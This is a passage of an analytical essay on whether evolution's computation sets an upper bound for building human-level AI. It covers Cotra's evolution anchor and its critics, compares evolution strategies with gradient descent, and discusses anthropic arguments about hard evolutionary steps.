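Cotra spent less time on this anchor than on the other five and thought the total could be too low or too high. It leaves out the cells that came before true neurons, and for the simplest early animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating a handful of neurons. The total could be too high because natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search needs, and luck often decided which animals survived. Cotra kept 10^41 as the central figure, calling this "an easy fudge", and put a spread of several orders of magnitude around it.

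### What about the world outside the brain?

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that a simulation of evolution has to compute the animals' environment as well as their neurons, because neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches. Even a program that learns to play Go needs a simulated environment, which in that case is the board.

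Sempere didn't know how detailed the world would have to be, so gave a very wide range. The low end is Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks, which runs on a home computer capable of about 5×10^11 FLOP per second. The high end is a whole Earth, simulated in as much detail as meteorologists now simulate the atmosphere.

Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* calculates how much computation each computer would perform over evolution's 10^16 seconds. The total is 5×10^27 FLOP for the Minecraft computer and 4×10^29 FLOP for a computer that has simulated the global atmosphere. Both are negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP.

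But a single Minecraft world couldn't hold 10^21 worms. If every worm needed its own copy, the environment would take 5×10^48 FLOP, fifty million times as much as the brains. Using only as much computation for the environment as for the brains would just double the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, the environment's share would be 2×10^10 FLOP per second per square meter. A plot ten meters square would have the power of about four Minecraft computers, shared by some 200 million worms. Whether this is enough depends on how much of the soil's detail matters to a worm, which nobody knows.

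Shulman and Bostrom had already suggested a way around the problem, which was to use an artificial environment that rewards reasoning directly. Such an environment might produce intelligence more efficiently than a copy of nature would, and AI programs often learn in very simple worlds, such as games or symbolic mathematics. They thought the environment most like nature was unlikely to be the best one.

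That reply works for engineers, who only want the result, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to know how much computation evolution used. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligence and made little progress. They also realized that such an estimate would be based on guesses about what would have been enough, rather than on what evolution actually needed. Sempere still thinks that a rerun using as much computation as evolution did would probably produce something as intelligent as people, but we don't know how much computation that is.

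### Counting atoms

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* counts atoms instead of neurons. It argues that neurons are the right thing to count when comparing training with a lifetime, because a child's brain activity directly improves the brain. Evolution improves DNA, which a firing neuron affects only by helping its owner survive and breed, just as a beating heart does. A true upper limit would therefore have to include whole bodies and their surroundings.

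The essay allows one operation per second for each atom. Its inputs are

10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment = 10^44 atoms

Over 10^16 seconds, that makes 10^60 FLOP. The essay gives 10^40 atoms and a total of 10^70 FLOP. Neither figure follows from the inputs, and they are inconsistent with each other, because 10^40 atoms would give 10^56 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt use 10^60 and attribute the 10^70 to a typo. If so, the typo carries over into the essay's conclusion, which puts the new total at about 10^30 times Cotra's, when the correct ratio is 10^19.

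Even the corrected total is very rough. Atoms constantly affect one another, so one operation per second is far too few, and the factor of a million for the rest of the world is little more than a placeholder.

The essay is right that selection doesn't favor neurons over hearts, but that doesn't mean we should count atoms. If all that matters is which animals breed, a simulation needs only enough detail to predict which ones do. Whether a long-legged wolf catches more prey depends on its speed and stamina, which a few equations can describe. Simulating every atom in its liver would take far more computation and add almost no information about how many pups it will have.

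### Counting joules

The researcher Ege Erdil tried to avoid choosing between neurons and atoms by starting with energy. As Ahuja and Schmidt explain, the Earth receives about 4×10^24 joules from the sun each year. A law of physics called Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at

k × T × ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, the minimum is 3×10^-23 joules, so the Earth's energy could pay for at most 10^47 erasures a year.

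Erdil then made four deductions:

| Reason | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2–3 |
| The Earth's surface is about 300 degrees above absolute zero, not 3 | 2 |
| Real systems use far more energy than the minimum | 4–5 |
| Most of the energy does nothing for evolution | 2–3 |

Together, these deductions remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The full range of deductions gives a total of 10^43 to 10^46.

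Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of the human body. They reasoned that a joule of food supports more computation in a person than the average joule of sunlight supports on Earth, so applying the human rate to all the energy should give an upper limit. They got 2×10^40 FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure, and recommended it as a tighter bound.

The inputs in Ahuja and Schmidt's text give a much larger number than their published bound of 2×10^40 FLOP. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 100 joules a second. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP per second, that is 10^13 FLOP per joule. A billion years of sunlight supplies 4×10^33 joules, enough for 4×10^46 FLOP at that rate, which is about two million times the published bound. Even the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power that they mention, 10^12 FLOP per second, gives 4×10^43 FLOP. They don't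 describe any reduction large enough to explain the difference, and they published the work as a draft with a warning that it might not be fully fact-checked. Until someone explains the gap, the published bound is a poor reason to lower Cotra's estimate.

This table brings the totals together, with the arithmetic corrected where the inputs allow it.

| Estimate | What it counts | Published total (FLOP) | Total from its inputs (FLOP) |
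|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Sunlight, at the body's efficiency | 2×10^40 | about 4×10^46 |
| Cotra | Nervous systems of worm-like animals | 10^41 | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | Neurons, mostly in insects | 3×10^38 to 3×10^51 | 3×10^41 to 3×10^51 |
| Erdil | Sunlight, with deductions | 10^45 | 10^43 to 10^46 |
| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* | Atoms | 10^70 | 10^60 |

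### The cost of testing an animal

Cotra estimates that a worm that lives for two weeks performs about 10^10 FLOP. Natural selection depends only on how many offspring the worm leaves. The 10^41 FLOP therefore went almost entirely to testing candidates, not to selection itself.

Even if selection had supplied all six billion bits that the human genome can hold, evolution would have used more than 10^31 FLOP on tests for each bit it kept. This is partly because the tests were wasteful. A worm with excellent genes may dry out in the sun on its second day, and the survivors keep using their neurons long after an observer could have told which of them were doing well. Shulman and Bostrom point out that testing is usually the part of an evolutionary program that takes the most computation too, but a programmer can stop a test early or design a shorter one. They expect that engineers could judge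 a candidate with far less computation than its brain would perform in a lifetime.

An engineer who wants to run nature's test of a fish on a computer has to simulate the water as well as the fish. In nature the water simply flowed, and nobody had to calculate how. The computation evolution used can therefore mean either the computation that neurons did or the computation a machine would need to reproduce the whole event. Cotra's total is an estimate of the first, and the atom count is an attempt at the second.

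Neurons don't perform floating-point operations, so the number of FLOP needed to simulate them depends on how detailed the simulation is. Nearly all of the ten orders of magnitude in Shulman and Bostrom's range come from the choice of neuron model, so better data on insect populations would hardly narrow it. Estimates for the human brain have the same problem. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a range from 10^12 to 7×10^21 FLOP per second and call the whole conversion "very weird". They doubt that FLOP are a suitable measure of what evolution did. They suspect that a total could be too low because it leaves out things that aren't computation, or too high because much of the work no longer needs to be done.

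### When would a rerun set an upper limit?

If all these problems were solved and we knew that rerunning evolution would take 10^41 FLOP, engineers would need at most that much to produce human-level intelligence, because they could always fall back on the rerun. They would probably need far less. Someone who takes three hours to get through a maze by trying every corridor might have taken two minutes by the shortest route. Much of evolution's optimization also went into immune systems and other things that engineers can skip. Shulman and Bostrom thought that a cleverer search could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to choose between these figures.

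The limit holds only if engineers could carry out the rerun, and they would need more than computing power. Ahuja and Schmidt summarize a review by Jennifer Lin that lists three other requirements. The first is an environment as rich as the one our ancestors lived in. The second is a space of possible brains to search, which must include something like a human brain. The third is a way to connect the brains to the environment, which means simulating at least parts of bodies, such as eyes and limbs.

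Lin didn't expect the environment to slow progress, given how good virtual worlds had become, though running it could take a large share of the computation. The space of possible brains is a harder problem. Evolution could alter anything that DNA influences, including how neurons connect, how they signal and how the wiring changes as an animal grows. The neural networks of 2020 varied in far fewer ways. Lin writes that the space evolution searched seems much larger "in a way that we don't even know how to specify".

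If the search space is too small, extra computation doesn't help, just as searching through every possible bicycle will never find an airplane. If it is too large, nearly all the candidates will be useless, and 10^41 FLOP may not be enough to find a good one. Evolution faced neither problem, since DNA and the chemistry of cells already defined a space that contained us. Engineers could copy that space exactly only by simulating how DNA builds a body, which would push the computation needed back up towards the atom count.

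A rerun of evolution might also fail because the original was lucky. If so, the computation used on Earth would understate what a typical attempt needs.

Cotra thought there was about a 10% chance that training a transformative AI with 2020's methods would take more computation than the evolution anchor. Cotra considered 25% defensible but couldn't see a case for 50% or more. One reason was that with the anchor's 10^41 FLOP, developers could train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020, on far more data than current trends suggest it would need. Nobody has experience with anything close to that size, so even an expert would struggle to justify being sure that such a model would fail. That argument is sensible, but it would work just as well if 10^41 had been chosen at random instead of estimated from evolution.

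### Next to the largest training runs

xAI's language model Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The next table compares it with some earlier runs and converts each into time on Cotra's scale, on which all the animals alive at any moment together perform 10^25 FLOP per second. The Olmo 3 figure uses a common rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per training token.

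| Model | Year | Training computation (FLOP) | Equivalent time in evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II | 2019 | 10^23 | 0.01 seconds |
| PaLM, a Google language model | 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | 0.25 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2×10^25 | 2 seconds |
| Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters) | 2025 | 10^24 | 0.1 seconds |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5×10^26 | 50 seconds |

Many of these figures are estimates that Epoch AI makes from the hardware, the cost or the model's test scores when a developer doesn't publish the computation used, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*. Companies may well have done larger, undisclosed runs. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run at the end of 2026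 would be around 5×10^27 FLOP, or a little over eight minutes of evolution.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because evolution's total includes every failed candidate, while a training run's total leaves out the experiments before it. But even if those experiments used a hundred times as much computation as the final run, Grok 4's total would still be more than twelve orders of magnitude below 10^41.

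AlphaStar could beat most people at StarCraft, a complicated strategy game. Cotra pointed out that it should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, thought to be tiny creatures like jellyfish, if evolution's computation were a good guide to how much each level of ability requires. By that standard, 50 seconds of evolution's computation shouldn't produce much ability. Skill at StarCraft never helped any animal survive, though, so evolution may not have selected for it. Cotra's better examples are recognizing objects and controlling movement, which natural selection favored for hundreds of millions of years. By 2020, machines had made substantial progress on both with a tiny fraction of the computation.

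## How much more efficient than natural selection are gradient descent and engineering?

We can compare the efficiency of two search methods by counting the tests each needs to reach the same result. If mutation and selection need a million tests to reduce a network's error to a given level and gradient descent needs ten thousand, gradient descent is 100 times as efficient on that task.

The ratio can be very different on another task. On Arthur's combination lock, starting over each time takes about 26^23 tries and keeping the correct letters takes at most 598, a ratio of about 6×10^29. But if the lock gives no sign that a letter is right until all 23 are, there is nothing to keep, so both methods take about 26^23 tries and the ratio is 1.

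### What a gradient saves

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a very simple form of evolution, with one neural network and no population. A program adds a small random number to each parameter and keeps the mutant only if its loss is no higher. They proved that if the mutations are small enough, the network moves down the gradient of the loss on average, even though the program never calculates that gradient.

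The proof assumes a fixed loss and parameters that can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Real populations meet neither condition, because what counts as fit changes whenever a predator or parasite does, and DNA has only four letters. The proof also doesn't imply that the two methods are equally fast. By its formula, each mutation the program tries moves the network an average of 0.4σ down the slope, but the mutation's length is about σ√n for a network with n parameters. With a million parameters, average progress is 1/2,500 of the mutation's length, because nearly all of the change is across the slope.

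Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, worked out how much slower searching without gradients can be. The method picks a random direction, measures how the loss changes a short way along it, and takes a step in proportion to the change. For smooth, bowl-shaped losses, it needs at most about n times as many steps as gradient descent, where n is the number of parameters. Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) later published this result in a journal.

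Nesterov notes that computer scientists have known since the early 1980s how to calculate the whole gradient, meaning all n slopes, with at most four times the computation needed to calculate the loss once. The program works backwards through its calculation of the loss and reuses the intermediate results, so it needs enough memory to store them. Each random step requires calculating the loss twice. In the worst case, random search therefore needs 2n calculations of the loss where gradient descent needs the equivalent of four, a ratio of n/2.

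A network with two million parameters then gives a ratio of exactly one million. This does not support Minsky's figure, because the ratio grows with the number of parameters. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, the ratio is 16 billion.

### When the worst case doesn't apply

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) reports that a random search method much like Nesterov's quickly improved pretrained models with billions of parameters. If random search slowed down in proportion to the number of parameters, it would be too slow to use on models this large, and adjusting far fewer parameters would make it much faster. In the paper, adjusting far fewer parameters made little difference to its speed.

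The paper's explanation has to do with curvature, or how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. Picture a long valley that slopes gently down to the sea. A random step takes a walker slightly towards the sea and mostly sideways, and sideways movement does harm only if it leads up the valley walls. In a network, most directions may be nearly flat, so random movement along them costs nothing. The slowdown then depends on

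effective rank = sum of the curvatures in all directions ÷ the largest curvature

If a million directions are all equally curved, the effective rank is a million and Nesterov's worst case applies. The effective rank is only 200 if 200 directions are equally curved and the rest are flat, however many parameters there are. Earlier studies found that adjusting fewer than 200 numbers can be enough to adapt a pretrained language model to a new task, so a low effective rank is plausible. But measuring it in a large model would take too much computation, so the paper has to assume it is low.

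Sometimes there is no gradient to calculate. No one has a formula for a wolf's number of pups that they could differentiate. Whether a model's final answer to a puzzle is right or wrong doesn't change smoothly with its parameters either. There is usually no gradient for the choices researchers make, such as how to connect the parts of a network or which data to collect. On problems like these, engineers get no direct advantage over natural selection from being able to calculate other gradients with little computation.

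### Evolution strategies on language models

Researchers have tested the difference with evolution strategies, a family of methods that date from the 1960s. The program makes N copies of a network, adds different random noise to the parameters of each, and scores them all. It then changes the original parameters by

α × the average of (score × noise)

where α sets the size of the change. Noise that led to high scores therefore counts for more. Natural selection is cruder, since a dead wolf contributes nothing to the next generation, while here even a bad mutant shows which direction to avoid.

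In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that evolution strategies could roughly match reinforcement learning on video games and simulated robots, but with more trials. Few people expected the method to work on language models, which have thousands of times more parameters.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested evolution strategies on seven pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each round tested only 30 mutants. The researchers allowed every method the same number of scored attempts. They tuned the settings of reinforcement learning separately for each model but used the same settings for evolution strategies on all of them.

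Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO, two standard forms of reinforcement learning. In most cases evolution strategies matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many attempts, so on this task they were the more efficient method, which is the reverse of the usual result.

This is probably because reinforcement learning doesn't have the true gradient here either. It estimates the gradient from rewards for whole answers, and it tries out variations by choosing each token partly at random. A long answer contains hundreds of these choices, and it's hard to tell from one score at the end which of them helped. Evolution strategies add noise to each mutant once, and the mutant then answers without further randomness, so its score reflects that one change. Qiu and colleagues think the noise may also smooth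 out a jagged landscape of rewards, but they don't yet have direct evidence.

They suggest that Salimans's team needed more trials because it used populations of 10,000. But Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) put that team's largest population at 1,440 in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. Both figures are far above 30, so the suggestion could still be right.

Sarkar and colleagues instead made very large populations practical. Noise for a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters normally takes almost 17 million random numbers per mutant. Their method, EGGROLL, generates the noise by multiplying a column of 4,096 random numbers by a row of 4,096, so it needs only 8,192. This made training more than a hundred times faster for models with billions of parameters. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that for a grid this size the shortcut adds only about 0.1% to the random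 error in each update, under a simplified model of the loss.

Sarkar and colleagues also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown. Given the same hardware and time, EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy and GRPO 23%. But EGGROLL generated about 630,000 answers in that time and GRPO only about 59,000, because GRPO needs much more memory per answer. So EGGROLL did better per hour, but this result doesn't show which method learns more from each answer.

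Both experiments on Countdown began with models that gradient descent had already trained on enormous amounts of text. Sarkar and colleagues also ran a test from scratch, in which a small network learned to predict the next character of a text. The largest population, with 1,048,576 mutants, reached a loss of 3.40 bits per character, while a comparable network trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data reached 3.58. Lower is better, and guessing blindly among all possible bytes would score 8. However, the evolved network took about 180 times as much processor time. A population of two did much worse, so the tiny populations that are enough to adapt a pretrained model are too small to train one from scratch.

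The factor of 180 is rough. The two networks had different designs, the baseline used the plainest form of gradient descent, and the evolved network ended with a better score, so stopping it at 3.58 would have reduced the factor. Even so, the factor is far below the worst case. A standard network of the baseline's size has about 5 million parameters, which would give a worst-case ratio of about 2.5 million.

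| Comparison | What it counts | Evolutionary search ÷ gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| Nesterov's worst case for 32 billion parameters | Computations of the loss | 16 billion |
| Sarkar and colleagues, training from scratch | Networks tested per update | about 1 million |
| Sarkar and colleagues, training from scratch | Processor time | 180 |
| Qiu and colleagues, Countdown | Attempts scored | less than 0.2 in most cases |

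The two middle rows describe the same experiment, but they differ by a factor of almost 6,000 because a processor can test thousands of similar mutants at the same time. The ratio also changes as the methods improve. Kaya and Hashemi found a way to test each direction of noise once instead of twice. Given equal time, their version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 comparisons and significantly worse in none.

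### The price of spreading a good gene

Natural selection is probably much less efficient than any of these programs, since it has no way to average the results from a million mutants into one update. By the formulas in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, which amounts to about 77 million animal lives. With a 1% advantage and a population of a million, it needs 2,763 generations and nearly 3 billion lives. Yudkowsky compares this to Henry Ford having to build one car, sell it, buy parts for 1.01 more cars, and continue that way up to a million cars, with no investors and no imitators.

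A breeder could find out whether the 3% gene is useful with far fewer animals. Suppose animals have one surviving offspring on average, with a standard deviation of about one, as in the simple model behind these formulas. By the usual statistical standards, comparing about 17,400 animals that have the gene with 17,400 that don't would give an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. The breeder could then breed only from animals with the gene. The test would take about 35,000 animals, compared with 77 million for natural selection, a ratio of about 2,200. The breeder is also much less likely to miss a good gene than natural selection, which loses 94% of new mutations with a 3% advantage by chance.

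This comparison understates the efficiency of natural selection, which tests many genes in the same animals. If a thousand useful genes were spreading at once, as sexual reproduction allows, each would take about 77,000 lives, only twice as many as the breeder needs. A good breeder could also test several genes at once, so the true ratio depends on how many each method can test together.

Natural selection has more trouble spreading genes that work only in combination. In Yudkowsky's example of genes A and B, B gives a 5% advantage to animals that also have A. While only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and a new copy has a 0.1% chance of spreading through the population. Once every animal has A, the chance is 10%. Improvements also don't spread between species. Foxes can't inherit a better venom that evolves in snakes, whereas programmers can reuse code that someone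 else posts online.

Yudkowsky recalls the biologist Cynthia Kenyon remarking that a graduate student can do things in an hour that evolution couldn't do in a billion years. Taken literally, her remark implies a ratio of at least 9 trillion. But Yudkowsky also points out that people can't build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly, which evolution has done. The ratio can therefore be very large or very small, depending on the task chosen.

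### What engineers can leave out

Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which evolution was inefficient as a search for intelligence. Natural selection keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can't use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. It can get stuck with a design that no small change improves, even when a better one exists. An engineer can notice this and start again from a different design, or set a series of gradually harder tests.

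Selection also often worked against intelligence. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, which may reduce an animal's number of offspring by more than cleverness increases it. In a very dangerous environment, most animals die before they can benefit from learning. Where selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement spreads slowly, which delays later improvements that depend on it.

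Engineers can avoid all of this, but it is hard to estimate how much computation that saves. Shulman and Bostrom suggest 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which lead to very different conclusions. Starting from Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, saving 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10^36, two billion times Grok 4's training run. Saving 25 leaves 10^16, which a home computer doing 5×10^11 FLOP per second could finish in under six hours. If any known method saved that much, a hobbyist would probably have evolved human-level AI by accident. We can therefore rule out 25 for methods people have already tried, but perhaps not for undiscovered ones.

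### Letting a language model choose the mutations

In a 2007 reply to readers of the same essay, Yudkowsky wrote that genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine candidate solutions, could design good programs of a few dozen lines but failed badly on anything larger. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, and hardly any of them work. The results of AutoML-Zero, a Google system from 2020, roughly fit that view. Starting from basic mathematical operations, it used random mutation and selection to evolve a small neural network that learned by gradient descent. This was impressive for a blind search, but people had invented such networks decades earlier.

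A language model can replace blind mutations with educated guesses. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs, uses language models to propose changes to them, and scores the results automatically. Qiu and colleagues list this use of language models as one of the popular directions in evolutionary computing.

Good guesses can greatly reduce the number of tests a search needs. Suppose a program has a fault that only one particular string of ten characters would fix. A keyboard has about 95 characters, so there are about 6×10^19 possible strings. If a language model gets the right one once in a hundred tries, blind guessing needs about 6×10^17 times as many tests. Each of the model's guesses takes far more computation than picking random characters, but not nearly enough to cancel that advantage.

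Only part of the saving comes from a better search method. The model guesses well because it was trained on an enormous amount of code that people wrote and debugged. It is also most useful when a computer can quickly check which of two programs is better. That is easy for a sorting routine but much harder for a new kind of learning system, which may look worse than existing ones until someone has trained it for weeks.

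### Albatrosses and airliners

We can also compare what evolution and engineers have made. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with several aircraft on two measures of efficiency, the distance flown per unit of energy and that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass. The table gives the average estimates for six of these flyers.

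| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model airplane that crossed the Atlantic | 0.12 | 32 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft | 111.7 | 1,490 |

The butterfly travels about 200 times as far per unit of energy as the best machine, partly because it weighs less than a gram and moving so little mass takes very little energy. After accounting for mass, the Zephyr is about 50 times as efficient as the albatross.

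AI Impacts originally compared the animals with only nine machines, and evolution did better on both measures. The albatross was two to eight times as efficient as the best machine, the 747, even after accounting for mass. When AI Impacts added the Zephyr in October 2022, human engineering went from a few times worse than evolution to 50 times better. AI Impacts calls its comparison weak evidence, because the sample is small and none of the flyers evolved or was built purely for efficiency. An albatross, for example, also has to find food and raise chicks, and a 747 has to carry several hundred people across an ocean quickly.

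The Wright Flyer of 1903 was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross, so engineers went from 50 times behind to 50 times ahead in little more than a century. Birds took far longer to evolve, but we can't calculate a ratio of search efficiency from this, because nobody has counted how many designs were tested in either process, and the engineers had birds to study. For most of that century, anyone who compared the best aircraft on the list with the albatross would also have concluded that evolution was better at producing efficient flyers.

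### From narrow tasks to general intelligence

None of these ratios measures how efficiently people can find a design for general intelligence. The language model experiments compare ways of adjusting the parameters of a network people had already designed, whereas evolution also had to find the learner's design. If researchers are evolution's counterpart, as Byrnes argues, the relevant ratio compares their ideas with mutations, and gradients that take little compute help only by making each idea quicker to test.

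The tasks also all come with a score. Gradient descent efficiently reduces whatever error it is given, even if that error measures the wrong thing. There is no agreed score for general intelligence, and researchers may have to discover what to measure as they work. Published comparisons are also a biased sample, because people mostly use gradient descent on problems where they expect it to work.

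Finally, a large ratio requires a slope to follow. If small improvements lead all the way from today's systems to human-level AI, calculating the slope saves an enormous number of tests. If an essential part of the design gives no benefit until it is complete, finding that part is like opening the lock that gives no sign when a letter is correct. Calculating the slope wouldn't help there, though understanding the problem might.

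There is still a good case that part of the advantage carries over. Much of evolution's waste was unrelated to what it was making. An engineer who avoids known lethal mistakes, repeats a test to rule out luck, and copies a success the same day will save effort on almost any problem. Gradient descent is also widely useful. It has trained networks to recognize objects, play Go and write code, with different designs and data for each but the same basic way of adjusting the parameters. In-context learning shows that it can sometimes produce a way of learning as well as a set of facts.

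I find it hard to believe, given all this, that engineers are no more efficient than natural selection at finding intelligent designs.

But a large advantage per test doesn't guarantee a large advantage per year, because evolution had so many more tests. If 10^21 worms are alive at any time and each lives for two weeks, about 3×10^22 worms are tested a year. Suppose AI researchers run ten million experiments a year. To make progress a million times faster than evolution did, they would need as much progress from each experiment as evolution made from about 3×10^21 worm lives. That may be less absurd than it sounds, since most of those lives did nothing to improve brains, but nobody has measured how the two compare.

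## Does the time evolution took show how hard intelligence is to find?

Dividing the time evolution took, T, by a speed-up factor makes sense only if T measures how hard it is for natural selection to find intelligence. We know T only from Earth, and we could not have measured it here if intelligence had not evolved.

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, illustrates the problem with the example of a barn that is losing wheat to either mice or rats. The farmer sets a trap that is too small to hold a rat, so catching a mouse doesn't count against rats. Earth's history is limited evidence in a similar way, because only a planet that produced intelligent life has anyone on it to study the record. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

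Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. In one, small improvements lead from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces it. Every civilization in either scenario finds that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, so we can't infer from that fact alone which scenario is true. If the second is true, a rerun of Earth's history would almost certainly fail, and T is only the time that one extraordinarily lucky planet took.

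### Why hard steps take about the same time

Perhaps we can learn more from how long evolution took to produce intelligence than from the fact that it did. In Carter's model, intelligence requires several steps in a fixed order, and each has a constant chance of happening per year once the previous one is complete. A step is hard if it would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable.

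Suppose only one step is needed and the planet is habitable for 5.5 billion years, which is Shulman and Bostrom's figure for Earth.

| Average time with no deadline | Planets that succeed | Average time on those planets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | nearly 100% | 100 million years |
| 1 billion years | 99.6% | 980 million years |
| 10 billion years | 42% | 2.5 billion years |
| 100 billion years | 5.4% | 2.72 billion years |
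| 1 trillion years | 0.5% | 2.75 billion years |

An easy step takes about its usual time, but a very hard one takes about half the habitable period on average, counting only planets where it happens. If the step is very unlikely, it is about equally unlikely in every century, so the dates when it happens are spread evenly over the whole period. Making the step harder reduces the number of planets where it happens but hardly changes the dates.

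If there are n hard steps, their dates divide the habitable period into n + 1 pieces, counting the time left at the end. The average length of each piece is

habitable period ÷ (n + 1)

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, illustrates this with five locks that someone has to pick in order, by trial and error, within an hour. With no deadline, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare attempts that succeed, they take an average of 0.0096, 0.075, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, leaving 0.24 hours before the deadline. ak1089, in *Five Locks*, simulated 200 million attempts at a similar puzzle with a half-hour limit. Only 162,767 succeeded, and in those the average times for the last two locks were within 1% of each other, although one lock was ten times harder.

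Suppose we watch one of Hanson's successful attempts and want to know how long a machine that works ten times faster would need to open the last lock. Dividing 0.24 hours by ten gives about a minute and a half, but the correct average is ten hours. Dividing T by a speed-up factor could produce an underestimate in the same way.

### How many hard steps were there?

The time left over does give some evidence of the number of hard steps. Earth will probably become uninhabitable in about 1.1 billion years, as the Sun gets brighter, so roughly a fifth of its habitable period remains. If the hard steps divide that period into pieces and the remaining piece is of typical length, there are five pieces and four hard steps. Carter assumed in 1983 that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, about 10 billion years, and therefore allowed only one or two hard steps. *The Timing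 of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports later estimates of four and of five or six, and one analysis in which as many as twelve still fit the data.

A much larger number of hard steps doesn't fit Earth's timeline. Among planets that complete n hard steps, the share that finish within the first 80% of the habitable period is 0.8^n, which is 21% for seven steps and one in five billion for a hundred. Hard steps are also unlikely to fall close together. If there were seven and the last one happened recently, the chance that another fell within the 6.5 million years since our split from chimpanzees is less than 1%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there has been at most one hard step since that split.

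A reply in a LessWrong discussion of their paper points out that someone might have expected human brains to require hundreds of improbable inventions, each of which AI researchers might have to repeat. The timing makes that unlikely, which is good news for engineers, but it can't rule out a single step that would normally take a trillion years.

The model also assumes that completed steps are never undone. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) adds disasters that can undo them. If these disasters harm complex life more than simple life, hard steps cluster closer to the present, and the last 500 million years may contain some that biologists have overlooked. Shulman and Bostrom had considered this possibility and expected the effect to be modest at plausible rates of catastrophe. Still, the possibility makes it less certain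 that at most one hard step was recent.

### Does our existence count as evidence?

Philosophers disagree about what we can infer from the fact that we exist. Shulman and Bostrom compare two principles by imagining that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. You know this, and you then learn that your room is one of the first ten.

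Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers of your kind who actually exist. You start with even odds on heads and tails. When you see that your room number is low, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone has a low number after heads but only 1% of people do after tails.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Under SIA, you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning that your room number is low then brings you back to even odds.

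Under SSA, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't favor either of Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios, because every civilization in both observes that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Under SIA, it favors the easy scenario by a factor of about 10^1000, because that scenario contains that many times more civilizations. Even if biologists had found evidence favoring the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard scenario is false.

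Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* gives an example that makes SIA more appealing. A radio show tosses a coin and phones one random number after heads or a hundred after tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. But SIA treats existing as if it were getting the call, and no one is there to be picked before they exist, while you would have been there even if the show hadn't called. SIA also has strange consequences. For example, anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

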